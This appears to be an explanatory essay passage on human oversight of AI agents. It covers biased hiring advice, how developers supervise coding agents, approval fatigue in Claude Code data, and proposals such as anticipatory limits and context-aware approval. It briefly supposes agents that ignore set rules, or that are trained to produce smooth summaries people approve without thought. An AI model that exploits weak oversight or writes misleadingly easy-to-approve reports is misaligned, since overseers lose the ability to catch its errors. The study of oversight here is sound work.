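Participants in the two experiments deferred to software to different degrees. The Americans copied its advice, while the European professionals ignored much of it and partly followed their own preferences. The tasks may explain the difference, since the European applicants varied in age, education and income, which gave participants more to have opinions about. In both experiments, bias in the advice carried over into the final decisions.

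The European result also shows that frequent disagreement with the software doesn't prove that oversight is working. A manager who overturns a third of an agent's rankings may be correcting its errors or favouring people like herself, and the override records that AESIA recommends don't show which.

In interviews after the experiment, 13 of the professionals said they wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether the resulting decisions were right. Guidance is easy to provide, but feedback is much harder in hiring because an employer rarely learns how well rejected applicants would have done. The participants also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so an overseer is unlikely to resist a biased tool that her employer is happy with.

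### When human oversight helped

This record has exceptions. Green cites an evaluation of a tool that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They could do so probably because they had other information about the family to compare with the score, which participants in many laboratory experiments do not have.

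*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reviews several other encouraging results. In one study, developers improved the fixes that agents proposed for critical bugs by revising them. In another, people made better decisions when the AI gave counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result (such as two more years of experience). In a third, people relied on AI less blindly when it expressed uncertainty in words.

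These findings qualify Green's pessimism about explanations. An explanation that only justifies the output can make a wrong answer more convincing, but one that shows how close the decision was gives the reviewer something to check. For the office agent, "rejected, but would have ranked 15th with a driving licence" is more useful to a manager than "limited relevant experience".

### What developers check and what they skip

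An agent's supervisor must judge a series of actions as well as a result. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom also worked there, about how they supervise coding agents. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't work well, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started over.

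Their reviews after the work was done relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and outputs for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

The last of these worries me more than the others would suggest at first sight.

Supervision is weakest when people know little about the work they are checking. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

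Developers supervised agents more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer whose code fed into a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know how it worked. Others let the agent run freely on prototypes. Several said that an agent's code was harder to review than their own, and that they had to reread everything after each correction in case the agent had changed something else.

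Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations by people who can't read everything. That is fair, though how well a shortcut works depends on what it relies on. Good tests catch many faults in ordering software, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an agent ranked eighty applicants fairly. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks. They show what developers said they did, but didn't measure how many errors the developers caught.

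### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the acceptance rate was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had at some point turned off requests, altogether or for a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off.

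Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people were attentive, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

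The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Part of the decline could also reflect differences among the testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests in Claude Code with an automated check, which has been the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

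The company was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It still recommends human review when the agent changes important live systems. The automated check also would not satisfy a mandate that requires a human decision, such as California's rule on insurance denials.

In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may have been matters of taste, and Anthropic doesn't report how many were right. But the difference suggests that people engage much more when they see a whole piece of work and their answer can change its direction.

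### Whether supervising agents wears down skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that operators lose practice as machines take over routine work and are then least prepared for the rare emergency when they must intervene.

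Agents add to this in several ways. The user is usually trying to finish a job while supervising the agent that does it. The agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, so approving becomes a habit. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it, and a beginner may never acquire that knowledge.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

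Good evidence supports parts of this argument. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with rapid loss of attention, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described feeling distant from code they hadn't written. (Passi is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.) The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from other settings, such as older forms of automation and essay writing with chatbots. Lasting skill loss among people who supervise agents remains a plausible prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more research.

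One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Anthropic's earlier usage data give the objection some support. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than new ones did, and may have learned where to look. But the finding covers months of use at most, and skills could still fade over years.

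Others expect better-aligned AI to make close supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated AI reliable enough for this, and that a flexible agent will always face users whose needs conflict. This debate has little bearing on the legal mandates, which require supervision however good the software is.

### Checking every action or only the consequential ones

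A calculation shows why the number of checks matters. An office agent that ran ten sessions a day of the typical size Anthropic found for Claude Code, with four prompts per session and ten actions per prompt, would take 400 actions a day. Anthropic also found that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, or four hours per working day.

Suppose that 20 of the agent's 400 daily actions are consequential, such as sending a letter or making a payment, and that one of those 20 is a harmful mistake. The agent then makes 20 harmful mistakes in a month of 20 working days. The manager could supervise the agent in three ways.

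| | Every action, quickly | Consequential actions, quickly | Consequential actions, carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per day | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Seconds per check | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| Time per day | 67 minutes | 3 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Share of harmful mistakes caught | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| Mistakes caught per month | 1 | 3 or 4 | 10 |

The 5% is the late rate from Anthropic's experiment, and the 17% is the early rate. The 50% is an assumption about what a person could do with two minutes and the original documents. On these figures, checking everything takes more than a quarter of the manager's four hours and catches the fewest mistakes.

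The result depends on the inputs. If she checked everything and caught 13.6% of mistakes, the average in Anthropic's experiment, she would catch about three a month, nearly as many as she would by quickly checking only the consequential actions. The quick checks would still save her more than an hour a day.

Selective review also depends on identifying the consequential actions correctly. If the software failed to flag half of the harmful mistakes, careful review would catch five a month instead of ten. The software would have to miss nine out of ten before careful review did no better than checking everything at the 5% rate.

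Selective review suits Monday's repair of the ordering software, where most actions are easy to undo. It saves much less work on Tuesday, because all sixty rejections are consequential and each applicant deserves a proper look. It also misses harm that builds up from many small actions, like the discounts in Anthropic's vending-machine experiment.

### Proposals for workable oversight

Researchers who accept these limits mostly propose moving human effort to where it helps most. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) start with the period before the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. She would gain nothing from the agent if she approved each reply, but she might discover a breach of confidence too late if she only looked at monthly patterns.

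In one proposal, the supervisor writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her, then inspects the logs and revises the rules. This can fail if she leaves out an important rule, the software represents a rule badly, the agent does not comply, or she overlooks the failure in the logs.

Baum and colleagues would hold the person who sets the limits answerable for the results even without fault, because she could have taken precautions. This approach suits an employer that chooses and configures its own agent. It is harsher on a junior employee who uses settings somebody else chose, and it could recreate the unfair blame that Green described. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't think their own team had chosen the model.

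The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues did not test it. The interviews show that experienced developers already work in a similar way, but they don't show that this helps developers catch more errors.

A pause before irreversible steps complements limits set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential action, and grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that the system should decide when to ask for approval based on everything the agent has done so far. Reading a customer database or sending an email may be harmless on its own, but an email to an outsider just after reading the database should be checked. The reviewer would also see the earlier steps that made the request risky.

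Kaptein and colleagues present a framework but no experiment, and two of them are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company in this field. The indirect evidence is encouraging, because Anthropic's testers did better when they had seen fewer requests and its users examined plans more closely. None of these studies directly compared people who approved every action with people who approved only the irreversible ones.

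There is stronger evidence for giving reviewers independent information. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the machine's, which prevents them from anchoring on its answer. Experiments on simpler AI advice have found that making people think first can reduce over-reliance, although people tend to dislike systems that require it. These findings give some support to the British parliamentary committee's demand for an independent view, but Dhanorkar and colleagues caution that most such experiments use artificial tasks.

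To save time, the manager could judge ten randomly chosen applications out of the eighty before she sees any scores. If her ranking differs sharply from the agent's, she has a reason to read the rest. This check would not protect each applicant individually, so it would supplement the reviews that Article 22 of the GDPR or Colorado's law may require.

The lawsuit alleging that Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim they denied suggests that reviewers' time and authority matter too. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval. The user of an office agent is usually also its supervisor, so separating the roles requires a second employee.

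The European professionals were free to reject any recommendation and still passed on the generic model's bias, so authority alone is not enough. The American participants all had the same four minutes, so their experiment can't show whether more time would have helped. A study that varied the time and the penalty for refusing would help regulators, because employers control both.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and planted errors. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment makes breaks sensible, but the experiment didn't include any. Planted errors work well as a measurement, since Anthropic used them to discover its testers' low catch rate, but that doesn't show whether they also make reviewers more careful afterwards. They also have drawbacks, since an employer could use the results to judge its staff, and employees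 might learn to spot the test without supervising any better.

Green would go further and require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before it could use the algorithm for important decisions. A private employer could apply the same test to an office agent by giving managers old applications with known ranking mistakes and counting how many mistakes they find before letting them supervise the ranking of new applications.
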